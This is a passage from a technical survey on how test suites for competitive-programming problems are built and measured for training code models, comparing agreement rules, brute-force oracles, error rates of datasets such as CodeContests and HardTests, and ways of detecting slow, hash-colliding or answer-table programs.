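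Chambon and colleagues worried that stricter rules would leave them mostly with easy problems, for which the original tests were already good enough. For one hard problem, the new tests cut the false positive rate from 20.3% to 3.0% but rejected 19.5% of correct solutions. A limit of 10% instead of 25% would have excluded this problem.

### Strict and loose agreement rules

The five datasets differ in how many solutions have to agree and in whether anything else checks the inputs:

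| Dataset | Source of the inputs | Solutions run | Agreement required | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Mutation of existing tests | 30 | All 30, on each input | No |
| CodeContests+ | Generator with about 20 commands | The ground truth solution | None described | Yes |
| HardTests | Short inputs written by a model, and generators | Up to 8 | Any two, on more than 90% of the inputs | Yes |
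| Klear-CodeTest | Generators for 80 regular and 20 extreme inputs | 2 | Both, on each input | No |
| DMC-Optim | Ten generators with 15 inputs each | Up to 10 | Any two, on all 15 inputs | No, but later filters |

The number of solutions in the table can be misleading. Running ten solutions sounds safer than running two, but it is easier to find two that agree among ten. If correct programs treat an invalid input in only two ways, any three of them include at least two that match. The table below gives the chance that such an input passes the agreement rule, assuming that the solutions agree on all the other inputs:

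| Agreement rule | Programs split evenly | Programs split 95% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 solutions | 2 in a billion | 21% |
| Both of two solutions | 50% | 90.5% |
| Any two of eight or ten | 100% | 100% |

Under the loosest rule, agreement does not protect against this kind of input. HardTests relies on its validators to remove it, and DMC-Optim relies on its later filters.

However, a strict rule also removes good tests. Suppose 1% of the accepted solutions for a problem have the same rare bug. A random choice of 30 includes at least one of them 26% of the time. When it does, every input that exposes the bug makes the 30 solutions disagree, so the builder discards the tests that would have caught the bug in a model's program. With two solutions, this happens only 2% of the time. If only two of ten solutions have to agree, a single faulty solution can't block a test. A reliable validator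 therefore also lets the builder use a looser agreement rule and keep more of the difficult tests without letting in more invalid inputs.

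## Tests for problems that have no accepted solution

Even the loosest agreement rule needs two accepted solutions, and a newly invented problem has none. Researchers invent problems because contest sites can't supply enough of them for training. *rStar-Coder* (2025), from a team led by Microsoft researchers, turned 37,754 human-written problems into 1.57 million new ones. New problems also lower the risk that a model trains on the same problems later used to test it.

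Nobody has solved the new problems, so a model has to write the program that produces the expected outputs. Its optimized solution to a hard problem is often wrong, and no judge can check it. A brute-force solution is therefore attractive again, even though it only works on small inputs.

### Ten small inputs and one large one

For problems without an accepted solution, He and colleagues adapted ALGO. A model still writes the brute-force solution and the validator, but the inputs are different. The model writes ten generators for edge cases, each of which runs once and must produce a small input, and one more generator for an input of the largest permitted size. The test with the largest input has no expected output, and a program passes it by printing anything before time runs out.

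In the AtCoder card puzzle mentioned earlier, brute force becomes too slow even on small inputs. Two rows have the same number of cards, and each card has a letter or is blank. The program has to determine whether the player can make the rows equal by replacing each blank with one of the letters a, t, c, o, d, e and r and reordering the cards within each row. Claude's brute-force solution tries every way to fill the blanks, then sorts both rows and compares them. Each blank multiplies the work by seven, so five blanks give 16,807 combinations and ten give 282 million. Even the limit of about ten cards per row can be too high, since two rows of ten can contain 20 blanks, far too many unless the program finds a match early. An optimized solution only has to count the cards of each letter.

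He and colleagues compared their tests with those of AceCoder, another system. In AceCoder's method, the model writes 20 complete tests, including the outputs, without running a program. A second model then solves the problem, and the system drops every test that its solution fails. These are the error rates on 165 AtCoder problems with 50 programs each:

| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate |
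|---|---|---|
| AceCoder | 32.49% | 2.59% |
| Brute-force solution, ten small inputs and one large one | 17.67% | 2.19% |

The low false negative rate suggests that the brute-force solutions were seldom wrong. A wrong brute-force solution makes nearly every correct program for its problem fail. If 28% of the brute-force solutions had been wrong, as on the CodeContests problems in ALGO, far more than 2.19% of the correct programs would probably have failed. This evidence is weaker for hard problems, because models and people write most of their correct programs for easy ones.

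The cause of the lower false positive rate is less clear, because the two methods also differ in input size. In one problem, the task is to find the most expensive cafeteria meal of one main dish and one side dish, given a list of forbidden pairs. There can be up to 100,000 dishes of each kind, so a program that tries every pair needs 10 billion steps and fails the large test. AceCoder's 16 tests for this problem have at most five dishes of each kind, and a slow program passed them all.

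The small inputs for the same problem are less impressive. He and colleagues print three of the ten generators. The first makes a single meal with no forbidden pairs, the second gives every dish the same price, and the third forbids only the cheapest meal. A program that ignores the forbidden pairs gives the right answer on all three. The complete set judged every submission correctly, so either another generator catches this mistake or no submission made it. AceCoder's first test forbids the most expensive meal, so it would catch the mistake.

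According to He and colleagues, none of the inputs are random, although their printed generator for the large cafeteria input chooses prices and forbidden pairs at random. Contestants instead rely on hundreds of random inputs. Ten designed inputs can expose rare cases that random ones would miss, but only if the model includes them. Once the brute-force solution exists, random tests take very little extra work. With three dishes of each kind, all at different prices, and three forbidden pairs, a third of random inputs forbid the most expensive meal.

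### AutoCode's two programs for each new problem

*AutoCode* creates a new problem by giving a model a random Codeforces problem of easy to medium difficulty and having it add, remove or change some of the conditions. The model then writes the new statement, an optimized reference solution and a brute-force solution. The system runs both solutions on a set of tests that fully covers small cases, and keeps the problem only if a checker finds their outputs consistent on every test.

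If the brute-force solution runs out of time on an input, this does not cause a rejection. The reference solution then goes unchecked on that input, so a bug that appears only on large inputs can go undetected.

Besides raising the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%, as mentioned earlier, the check filtered out 27%. If this means 27% of all the problems, the numbers per 100 problems are roughly:

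| | Reference solution right | Reference solution wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Removed | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Kept | 69 | 4 | 73 |

In *AutoCode*, "27% of error-prone problems" probably means 27% of all the problems, though it could mean 27% of the wrong ones. The second reading would remove only about 4 of the 14 wrong ones, so the share of right solutions could reach at most 90%. The expert ratings also support the first reading. Experts rated 61.6% of the generated problems good enough for training, and over 80% of those that passed the check. If 73 of every 100 problems passed, 61.6 would be 84% of them.

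On this reading, the check removed more correct reference solutions than incorrect ones. When a correct solution fails the comparison, the error is usually in the brute-force solution or the checker. About 20% of the correct solutions failed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the brute-force solution as very unlikely to be incorrect. Losing good problems matters little when a model can write more, but the lost problems may mostly be those for which even a brute-force solution is difficult.

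About 4.2% of the problems were solvable, but not by the model that had written them. These could be valuable for training, because the model still has something to learn from them. The comparison discards such a problem whenever it detects that the reference solution is wrong. The method of He and colleagues could keep the problem, because it needs only a correct brute-force solution.

### Samples written by the same model

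For an invented problem, the model also writes the samples, so they protect less against a misreading than a problem setter's samples would. They can also be wrong, as happened in a problem that *AutoCode* presents as an example of contest quality.

The input is a grid of zeros and ones. The program chooses a rectangle of a given size and flips whole rows and columns inside it, turning zeros into ones and ones into zeros. The rectangle's border, apart from the corners, must become all ones and the interior all zeros. The answer is the smallest number of flips, or −1 if no rectangle works.

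The second sample gives 5 as the answer for a six-by-six grid and a rectangle of five rows and four columns, but under the rules of the statement the answer should be −1. The third and fourth rows of the grid are 001010 and 111111. Wherever the rectangle is placed, both are among its three middle rows, which must all end up as 1001. Flipping a column changes both rows in the same way, and flipping a row inverts every digit in it, so the two rows can become identical only if they start out identical or opposite within the chosen columns. Since the fourth row is all ones, the third would need four equal digits side by side, which it doesn't have.

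Running a correct program on the samples exposes this kind of error. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a similar filter for problems that a model invented from ideas in computer science papers, from a list of 1,000 algorithms, or by combining two problems into one. The developers checked the generated solutions against tests, and the tests against solutions known to be correct, which removed incorrect tests and statements that contradicted their examples. The report does not mention brute-force solutions. If nobody has solved a problem, the solution used to check the tests must also come from a model, so the filter is only as reliable as that solution.

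### Agreement among optimized solutions

*rStar-Coder* used no brute-force solutions. For each new problem, it had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write 16 solutions and ran them on at least 50 inputs of widely varying size. If enough solutions gave identical outputs on all of the inputs, it accepted both the solutions and the outputs. The argument is that correct solutions agree, while wrong ones usually go wrong in different ways.

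The threshold was 60%, or ten of the 16 solutions. For problems derived from harder Codeforces problems it was 40%, or seven solutions, so in principle two groups of seven could disagree with each other and both meet it. Of the 1.57 million problems, 380,560 (24%) were kept.

Unlike a brute-force solution, this method can label large inputs. To measure its accuracy, the team used majority vote to label 3,150 inputs for 64 human-written problems with known solutions. Of these labels, 96.8% were correct, compared with 12.7% when GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly.

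However, one wrong output is enough to deny a correct program its reward. If errors were spread evenly and independently, only about 20% of problems with 50 tests would have no wrong outputs. In practice, errors probably cluster in a few problems, because a solution based on a misreading of the statement is wrong on many inputs. The 64 problems were also clearer than many invented ones are likely to be, because experts had written them.

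*X-Coder* used invented problems and set their expected outputs by a vote among solutions from several models. Human auditors checked a sample of 150 problems and found that 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had correct expected outputs. Nearly all the wrong outputs came from one easily detected mistake, in which a problem asked for a function without specifying an input and output format and its tests had empty expected outputs. The developers added a filter for this mistake before building the final dataset.

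The same paper measures how much mixing models helps. On 500 existing problems, votes among four solutions by DeepSeek-R1 gave the right output 89.91% of the time. Replacing two of them with solutions by Qwen3-235B raised this to 92.55%. Doubling the mixed group to eight added only 0.4 percentage points. Solutions from one model evidently share errors, and adding a second model corrects some of them.

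### A brute-force solution before the vote

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniCode*, combined the two approaches to build a benchmark of new problems:

1. A model writes several brute-force solutions, and their agreement determines the expected outputs for small inputs.
2. Models write optimized solutions, and the system discards any that differ from the brute-force outputs.
3. The remaining solutions vote on large inputs. An output needs a strict majority.
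4. If there is no majority, another model chooses between the two most common outputs. If it can't decide, the system drops the input.

The brute-force solution runs only on small inputs, but it determines which optimized solutions have their outputs counted in the vote on large ones. This is especially useful when a new problem closely resembles a famous one. Suppose the original problem is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and the new version also allows equal neighbours. The answer for [2, 2] changes from 1 to 2. Several optimized solutions may repeat the familiar algorithm and output 1, which would win a vote. A brute-force solution that tries every subsequence under the new rule would output 2, so those solutions would be excluded from the vote.

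Zheng and colleagues tested each part on 80 existing problems with about 200 human submissions each. Expressed as error rates, their results are:

| Source of the expected outputs | Inputs | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in the style of *rStar-Coder* | Random | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Brute-force solution only | Small random | 8.1% | 18.5% |
| Vote among all solutions | All kinds | 13.3% | 14.8% |
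| Vote among solutions that passed the brute-force check | All kinds | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| All four steps | All kinds | 5.5% | 14.0% |

The brute-force check cut the false negative rate from 13.3% to 6.2% because fewer wrong outputs won the vote. The rate of failures shared by several solutions fell from 18.7% to 5.2%. The false positive rate hardly changed, as expected, because a better oracle doesn't make the inputs harder. Adding inputs aimed at slow programs and unusual cases did more to reduce false positives. With only 80 problems, differences of about a point mean little, but the drop in false negatives is large enough to be convincing.

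### Certified tests in Solvita

A system may also have to solve a new problem without access to the official tests. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this situation, in which one agent writes tests while others write and attack solutions. The testing agent writes a generator, a validator, a checker if necessary, and a reference solution that has to reproduce the sample outputs.

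The agent then produces more tests and submits each one to a separate check. The check uses a custom checker if possible, otherwise a solution known to be correct, and as a last resort an exact comparison of outputs. Tests that pass are certified. The agent then divides the number of certified tests by the number it aimed for, so 36 certified tests out of a target of 40 give a ratio of 0.9. If the ratio is below a set threshold, the agent discards the tests and tries another kind of reference solution. Brute force is one kind, and the system learns from experience which kind suits which problem.

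The certified tests alone had a false positive rate of 20.2% and a false negative rate of 3.9% on problems with known verdicts, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. Adding inputs from the attacking agent, which looks for weaknesses in a particular program, cut the false positive rate to 9.4% and raised the false negative rate only to 4.6%.

These rates may not hold for invented problems. The system trained on contest problems that came with correct solutions and verdicts, and neither exists for a problem that nobody has solved. Without them, certification may mean only that two model-written programs agree.

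One of the system's prompts also recommends an ordinary stress test. The model should write a brute-force solution in Python and an optimized one in C++, and proceed only if they agree on at least five random inputs and the optimized one is fast enough on a difficult large input. Five inputs are very few, since a bug that appears on 45% of inputs still has a 5% chance of going undetected.

CP-AGENT, which also works on given problems, uses a stricter prompt for the brute-force solution. Wang and colleagues tell the model to put clarity before speed and to avoid all optimizations and advanced algorithms.

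### Writing the program before the statement

If a program defines the problem, the expected outputs it produces can't be wrong. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) uses this approach to help a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a single hard problem. One copy of the model invents related practice problems and another tries to solve them.

The copy of the model that invents problems first drafts a problem and a Python program. It then rewrites the statement, the sample and the test inputs to match what the program does. Running the program on those inputs gives the expected outputs. A filter removes problems whose programs crash, run out of time or give the same output for every test input. The program is correct by definition, so there is no brute-force solution to compare it with.

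Any mistake is now a mismatch between the program and the statement. Suppose the program for the largest-sum problem starts `best` at 0. If the new statement allows an empty run, the problem is different but still usable. If it still requires a non-empty run, a correct solution fails every test that has only negative numbers.

The training rewards discourage some of these mismatches. If a share r of the attempts passes the tests, the inventing copy receives

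1 − 2 × |r − ½|

This gives 1 when half the attempts pass and 0 when all or none do. A problem whose statement is so misleading that every attempt fails therefore gets no reward. But if half the attempts make the same mistake as the program and the other half follow the statement correctly, the problem gets the full reward, and the solving copy learns to make the mistake.

The practice problems were still useful. Yoshiyama and colleagues report that the share of correct programs rose by 35 percentage points on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, when the model could not check its answers to the target problem.

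## How many wrong and slow programs pass

Researchers measure how often a set of tests gives the wrong verdict by running it on programs they already know to be right or wrong. They know this from reading the code or from the official judge.

### Fifty programs checked by hand

In 2022, Li and colleagues randomly picked 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had solved according to the tests, and examined the code of one passing program for each. They did this for CodeContests with and without its mutated tests, and for two older collections, APPS and HumanEval.

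| Tests | Tests per problem | Wrong programs among those that passed | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests without mutated tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These are shares of the passing programs, or 100% minus precision, not false positive rates.

In the finished dataset, 2 of the 50 programs were wrong and another 21 were too slow. With so few programs, the true share of wrong ones could be as high as 14%, and the share of wrong or slow ones could be anywhere from 32% to 61%. Some of the improvement came from dropping problems that had too few tests.

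More attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass. The model wrote a million programs for each CodeContests problem, so even a kind of wrong program that passes once in 100,000 attempts would turn up about ten times. The 4% is more impressive given that the model wrote only 10,000 programs per problem for APPS and 200 for HumanEval.

### Two slow programs that passed

Slow programs were the main remaining weakness, and He and colleagues print two that show how such programs pass. Both were written by small language models and give correct outputs, but exceed the time limit on the official tests.

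One problem, which the paper labels ABC117C, gives a list of up to 200,000 numbers. The task is to multiply the two numbers in every pair, add the products, and print the remainder after division by 1,000,000,007. For [2, 3, 4] the sum is 6 + 8 + 12 = 26. A fast solution squares the sum of the list, which counts every number's square once and every pair's product twice. It then subtracts the squares and halves the rest. In the example, this gives (81 − 29)/2 = 26. For a list of n numbers, this method takes about n steps.

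The model's program goes through all the pairs instead, which means 20 billion products for the longest list. It passed the tests in TACO, a 2023 dataset for which a language model wrote the inputs directly. It also passed HardTests' short inputs, which have at most 300 characters. An input of that length can hold about 150 one-digit numbers, or 11,000 pairs, which a computer gets through in about a hundredth of a millisecond.

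The random generator in HardTests caught the program. It chooses each list's length uniformly at random between 2 and 200,000, so about half of its lists have more than 100,000 numbers and therefore more than 5 billion pairs. The number of pairs depends only on the length, so the values don't matter.

In the other problem, ABC139C, up to 100,000 squares of different heights stand in a row. A walker starts on any square and moves right as long as the next square is not higher. The task is to find the largest number of moves. A fast solution goes through the row once, counting moves and resetting the count at every rise. The model's program simulates the whole walk from every starting square.

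Large random inputs do not slow this program down. A walk of at least k moves requires k + 1 heights in falling order, and random heights are in that order with probability 1/(k + 1)!, ignoring ties. The average number of moves from a random square is therefore

1/2! + 1/3! + 1/4! + … = e − 2 ≈ 0.72

The program needs one more comparison to detect the end of each walk, so it makes about 172,000 comparisons for a random row of 100,000 squares. If the heights fall all the way from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program makes 5 billion comparisons. A random row almost never comes close to that, since even a falling run of ten squares appears in only about 3% of random rows of this length.

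HardTests caught the program with one of the inputs aimed at flawed solutions. The language model had written three generators for this problem, one each for a falling row, a rising row and a row that alternates between high and low. Only the falling row makes the program slow. None of the generators uses random numbers, so running each ten times gives ten copies of the same input.

HardTests also compares its tests with those from SymPrompt, a method in which a model writes tests to cover as many of a program's branches as possible. Of 163 programs written by GPT-4o, 36 were too slow. The HardTests tests rejected all 36, but none ran out of time on SymPrompt's tests. For a problem that allows trees of up to 100,000 nodes, the largest tree in SymPrompt's tests had eight nodes.

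Large tests can also reject correct programs. For the same tree problem, HardTests rejected three slow programs and the one correct program, which ran out of time. This can happen when a test is near the size limit and the dataset builder's computer is slower than the judge's.

### Error rates of five datasets

Official verdicts make much larger measurements possible. *AutoCode* compares five sets of tests on 195,988 human submissions, 26 for each of 7,538 problems. The judge had accepted half of the submissions for each problem.

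| Tests | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

The four older datasets reject far more correct programs than their construction would suggest. Among them, the datasets that pass fewer wrong programs also reject more correct ones. CodeContests passes the fewest wrong programs and rejects the most correct ones, while HardTests does the reverse.

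Wang and colleagues found a likely reason when they tested CodeContests and CodeContests+ on 1.72 million submissions, up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect for each of 10,166 problems. For over 4,000 of the problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of both the correct and the incorrect programs.

The two main causes were invalid inputs and missing checkers for problems with several right answers. Those 4,000 problems are 39% of the total. If the share was the same among *AutoCode*'s problems, they would account for at least 35 of the 46 percentage points in CodeContests' false negative rate.

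In CodeContests+, almost twice as many problems as in CodeContests had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. Even the smallest version of CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests, with about a quarter as many tests per problem.

The problems in the CodeContests test set, which is used to compare models, have similar faults. Of the 122 test problems with correct Python 3 solutions, 35 (29%) have tests that reject at least one of those solutions. Invalid mutated inputs are again one of the causes. A problem counts even if its tests reject only one correct solution, so the 29% is not a false negative rate.

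### Why precision collapses on hard problems

A false positive rate of 12% sounds tolerable, but precision also depends on the share of correct programs. Let s be that share, t the share of correct programs that pass, and f the false positive rate. Then a share st of all the programs is correct and passes, and a share (1 − s)f is wrong and passes, so

precision = st / (st + (1 − s)f)

For HardTests, the rates in *AutoCode* give t = 0.742 and f = 0.121. If a model gets 10% of its programs right, 7.4% of all its programs are correct and pass, while 10.9% are wrong and pass. Precision is then 41%, so most of the programs that pass are wrong.

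| Share of correct programs | CodeContests | HardTests | AutoCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 86% | 96% |
| 10% | 44% | 41% | 72% |
| 1% | 7% | 6% | 19% |

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by t/f, which is about 6 for HardTests and 23 for AutoCode. If one program in ten is correct, the odds are 1 to 9 before testing. Passing HardTests raises them to about 6 to 9, so a program that passes is still more likely to be wrong than correct.

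On hard problems few programs are correct, so precision falls even if the error rates stay the same. He and colleagues measured precision directly on 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, with ten programs per problem from each of three models. They also judged human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for GPT-4o and for people:

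| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 99.5% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| People | CodeContests | 94.2% | 87.5% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
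| People | HardTests | 93.3% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 64.2% |

On the hardest problems, the same CodeContests tests have a precision of 10.8% for the small model and 57.7% for GPT-4o. This gap could arise because the small model writes fewer correct programs. If all correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones passed, then by the formula the small model got 1.2% of its programs right and GPT-4o 12%. The false positive rate probably also rises with difficulty, since hard problems offer more ways to write a program that gives correct answers but runs too slowly.

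The figures for the hardest problems rest on very few correct programs. On the AtCoder part, the small model's percentages are consistent with a total of only 15 correct programs. If so, tests made by the CodeContests method passed all 15 along with 95 wrong programs, and HardTests passed 14 along with 10 wrong ones. The difference is large, but 14 correct programs out of the 24 that HardTests passed is compatible with a precision anywhere from about 37% to 78%.

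Another weakness of the Codeforces part is its uneven sampling. He and colleagues had to submit the models' programs to the site by hand, so they submitted only 50% of the programs for problems on which the datasets disagreed and 5% for problems on which the datasets all agreed. They do not mention correcting for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 40 programs from the first group pass a set of tests and 20 of them are correct, while 400 from the second group pass and 380 are correct. The tests' precision is 91%, because 400 of the 440 passing programs are correct. A sample of 20 passing programs from each group would contain 10 correct programs from the first and 19 from the second, which gives a precision of only 72.5%. Sampling equally from both groups therefore makes the tests look worse than they are and probably exaggerates the differences between datasets. The AtCoder part avoids this problem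 because official tests were available for every program. In that part, the average precision for the small model was 85.2% with HardTests and 56.4% with tests made by the CodeContests method.

A better model can also write better tests. When He and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o to write tests for 500 AtCoder problems, precision on the hardest problems rose from 84.2% to 93.2%. The share of correct programs that passed fell only from 98.0% to 96.9%.

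### Why the measurements disagree

HardTests has much better precision than CodeContests for all three models, but *AutoCode* finds that HardTests passes 12.1% of wrong programs and CodeContests passes 7.7%. Both results can be right, because the measurements used different programs and CodeContests contains many invalid tests.

HardTests' advantage over CodeContests depends heavily on the source of the programs. Averaged over the difficulty levels, its precision is 27.6 percentage points higher on programs from the smallest model, 8.6 points higher on those from GPT-4o, and only 1.2 points higher on those written by people. *AutoCode* used only human submissions in this comparison. Slow programs are rarer among these, so large tests have fewer programs to reject.

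The figures for human submissions from He and colleagues even point in the same direction as *AutoCode*. Solving the precision formula for the false positive rate gives

f = s/(1 − s) × t × (1 − precision)/precision

He and colleagues do not report s, but it should be the same for both datasets if they ran the same programs on each, so it cancels out when we divide one rate by the other. On this calculation, HardTests passed 21% more wrong human programs than CodeContests at level 1, 29% more at level 2 and 7% more at level 3, but 18% fewer at level 4 and above. Its precision looks better or about equal partly because it passes more of the correct programs.

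Invalid tests explain much of the remaining gap, because tests that every program fails lower the false positive rate. If the CodeContests tests reject every program for 39% of the problems in *AutoCode*, the false positive rate for the other 61% would be 7.7%/0.61, or 12.6%, about the same as the 12.1% for HardTests. However, HardTests rejects a quarter of the correct programs, so its false positive rate is probably too low for the same reason.

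In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made a third measurement, using 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, half of which needed a special checker. They improved the validators and checkers, discarded every test that the new validators rejected, and judged C++ submissions with the remaining tests.

| Dataset | Valid tests | False positives, ordinary problems | False positives, problems with a checker | False negatives, ordinary problems | False negatives, problems with a checker |
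|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 23.7% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 20.8% | 24.6% | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 14.3% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

Without its invalid tests, CodeContests rejects almost no correct programs on ordinary problems, but it passes about three times as many wrong ones as *AutoCode* reports. It no longer leads HardTests, which is slightly better on ordinary problems and slightly worse on those with a checker.

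Invalid tests may not be the whole explanation, because the false positive rate of HardTests also rose, from 12.1% to between 21% and 25%, although only 2.7% of its tests were invalid. That small share can still affect many problems. HardTests has 39 tests per problem on average, so if the invalid ones were spread at random, about 65% of the problems would have at least one. But the two measurements also used different problems and submissions, and the wrong programs in the later one may have been harder to catch.

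Once the invalid tests are removed, HardTests and CodeContests are about equally good at catching wrong programs written by people. HardTests is clearly better on programs written by models because it catches more of the slow ones. TACO does better than either on human programs, both in this table and in the data from He and colleagues, but it also rejects more of the correct ones.

### How much each kind of test contributes

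*AutoCode* includes a second measurement that is closer to the conditions of training. It used 720 recent Codeforces problems with 33 programs each, all written by language models, and the official judge had accepted a quarter of them. GPT-5 wrote the tests. *AutoCode* also reports what happened when the developers left out one kind of test at a time:

| Tests | False positive rate | False negative rate |
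|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Without exhaustive small inputs | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Without random and extreme inputs | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Without inputs aimed at slow programs | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Leaving out the exhaustive small inputs let about 70 more of the roughly 17,800 wrong programs pass, so small inputs are worth including even alongside inputs thousands of times larger. They appear to matter more than the other two kinds, but each false positive rate has a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. Leaving out the inputs aimed at slow programs made little difference, probably because large random inputs catch many of the same programs, as they did in the pair-sum problem.

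These error rates are much lower than the 3.7% and 14.1% that AutoCode's tests had on the older problems. But a different model, o3, wrote those tests, and the programs they checked were human submissions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better tests.

Extra tests help less if they all catch the same mistakes. When He and colleagues removed 60% of the official AtCoder tests at random, precision fell by only 0.6%. Removing 60% of HardTests lowered precision by 5.9%, which suggests that its tests overlap less and that adding more would probably still help.

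Harder contests seem to need more of their official tests to catch faulty programs. In *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 232 problems from the ICPC and China's national olympiad, with about 32 official tests each. Every model they tried, including the strongest available at the time, solved fewer problems as the number of tests increased.

### Attacks on programs that had passed

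Shi and colleagues collected about 6,000 submissions that passed the tests in CodeContests+ although their official label was "incorrect". Their agent, CodeHacker, reads the problem and one of these programs, then tries to write a valid input on which the program fails. A known correct solution supplies the expected output.

The agent works much like a Codeforces contestant who is trying to hack another's solution:

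1. It looks for a weakness in the code and checks its suspicion by running the program on a small input. If it suspects that the program cannot handle a graph in several pieces, it might try two unconnected nodes.
2. It calculates whether a large input would exceed the time limit or cause an integer overflow.
3. It writes a generator for an input that exploits the weakness.
4. If the input is invalid or the program survives, the agent uses the result to try again.

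A separate part of the agent runs ordinary stress tests with large or unusual inputs.

The agent broke 64.8% of the programs with DeepSeek V3.2 as the underlying model and 51.4% with GPT-5-Mini. Turning off DeepSeek's extended reasoning cut its success rate to 23.8%, so the agent did not find these inputs by luck alone. GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points when the agent could not try again. It fell by only 1.3 points without the stress tests, presumably because the programs had already survived many generated tests.

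Some of the programs had a bug that random tests would almost never find. To compare long strings, a program may turn each into a number, called a hash, and compare only the hashes. It gives a wrong answer when two different strings have the same hash. With 4 billion possible hashes, the chance that two random strings have the same one is 1 in 4 billion. But about 75,000 random strings form 2.8 billion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair matches is about 50%. CodeHacker searches for such a pair and puts it in a test. Only about 0.4% of the submissions used hashes that it could attack this way, and it broke all of those submissions.

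Other bugs had gone undetected because of faults in the validators. One Codeforces problem involves memory blocks of size 2ᵇ, where b can be 0. The validator in CodeContests+ required b to be at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1, and a program that mishandled such blocks would still pass. A validator for another problem allowed almost 2 million pairs of friends, although the problem statement limits them to 100,000. In that case, a correct program may instead fail by running out of time on the oversized input.

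With the successful attacks added, the tests rejected 96.1% of wrong programs on the problems with a checker, up from 84.0%, and 96.3% on ordinary problems, up from 85.7%. These figures are probably too optimistic for new programs, because the agent designed its tests to break submissions from the same collection.

Shi and colleagues also used the stronger tests to judge programs written by models. The share of problems that DeepSeek V3.2 solved on the first attempt fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of the programs that had passed now failed. For Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, the share fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of them failed.

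## Special cases and stored answers: what the comparison can tell apart

A program may handle some inputs separately, for example by switching to another method for short lists or looking up answers in a table the programmer filled in beforehand. Experienced programmers do both to save time, but a program that works only on its tests can have the same form.

### Branches and tables in sound programs

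C++'s sorting function, `std::sort`, uses different methods for short and long lists. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) describes how the original version used quicksort, which splits a list around one of its elements and repeats this on each part. Once a part had fewer than 16 elements, the function left it for insertion sort, which moves one element at a time into place. Insertion sort takes about n² steps on a random list of n elements but is very quick when the list is short. The version from the compiler project LLVM had handwritten comparisons for up to five elements and used insertion sort for up to 30 simple values, such as integers.

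The *Multiplication* page of the manual for GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, lists seven algorithms for multiplying two numbers of equal length. GMP switches from each algorithm to the next when the numbers reach a certain size.

A table of stored answers is just as sound if a correct general algorithm handles everything else. For the largest-sum problem, such a program could look like this:

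```python
def optimized(a):
    if tuple(a) in stored:
        return stored[tuple(a)]
    return one_pass(a)
```

If the last line were `return 3`, the program would still pass every test whose answer is in the table. Both versions run the same code on those inputs, so only an input outside the table can distinguish them.

The sound version can still contain a wrong entry. If the table holds one wrong answer for a list of five numbers from −3 to 3, a thousand random lists of that kind have only a 6% chance of including that list. Running the brute-force solution once on every stored list is a better check.

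### Fresh inputs against stored answers

Suppose a program stores the answers to 200 tests, each a different list of five integers from −3 to 3, and gives a wrong answer for every other list. There are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible lists, so the program answers a new random list correctly with probability 200/16,807, or 1.2%. It answers three in a row correctly with a probability of about 2 in a million.

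A program that guesses the most common answer does better. For these lists that answer is 3, which is right for 3,985 of them. With `return 3` as its last line, the program passes one fresh test about 25% of the time and three about 1.5% of the time. It takes ten fresh tests to bring its chance of passing them all below one in a million.

Guessing works even better when there are only two possible answers. In the Backspace tests with six and four letters, all "a" or "b", 13 of every 16 answers are "No". A program that prints "No" for everything outside its table therefore passes ten fresh tests at least 12% of the time.

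A builder who has kept the generator and the brute-force solution, rather than only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, can create fresh tests for each grading by changing the seed and calculating the new expected outputs.

### Programs that are right on every small input

Fresh inputs can't expose a table of stored answers once the table covers everything the generator can produce. There are 19,607 lists of one to five integers from −3 to 3, few enough to store. A program that only looks up answers in this table passes every stress test on such lists, whatever the seed. Its outputs are correct, but they provide no evidence about how the program handles longer lists.

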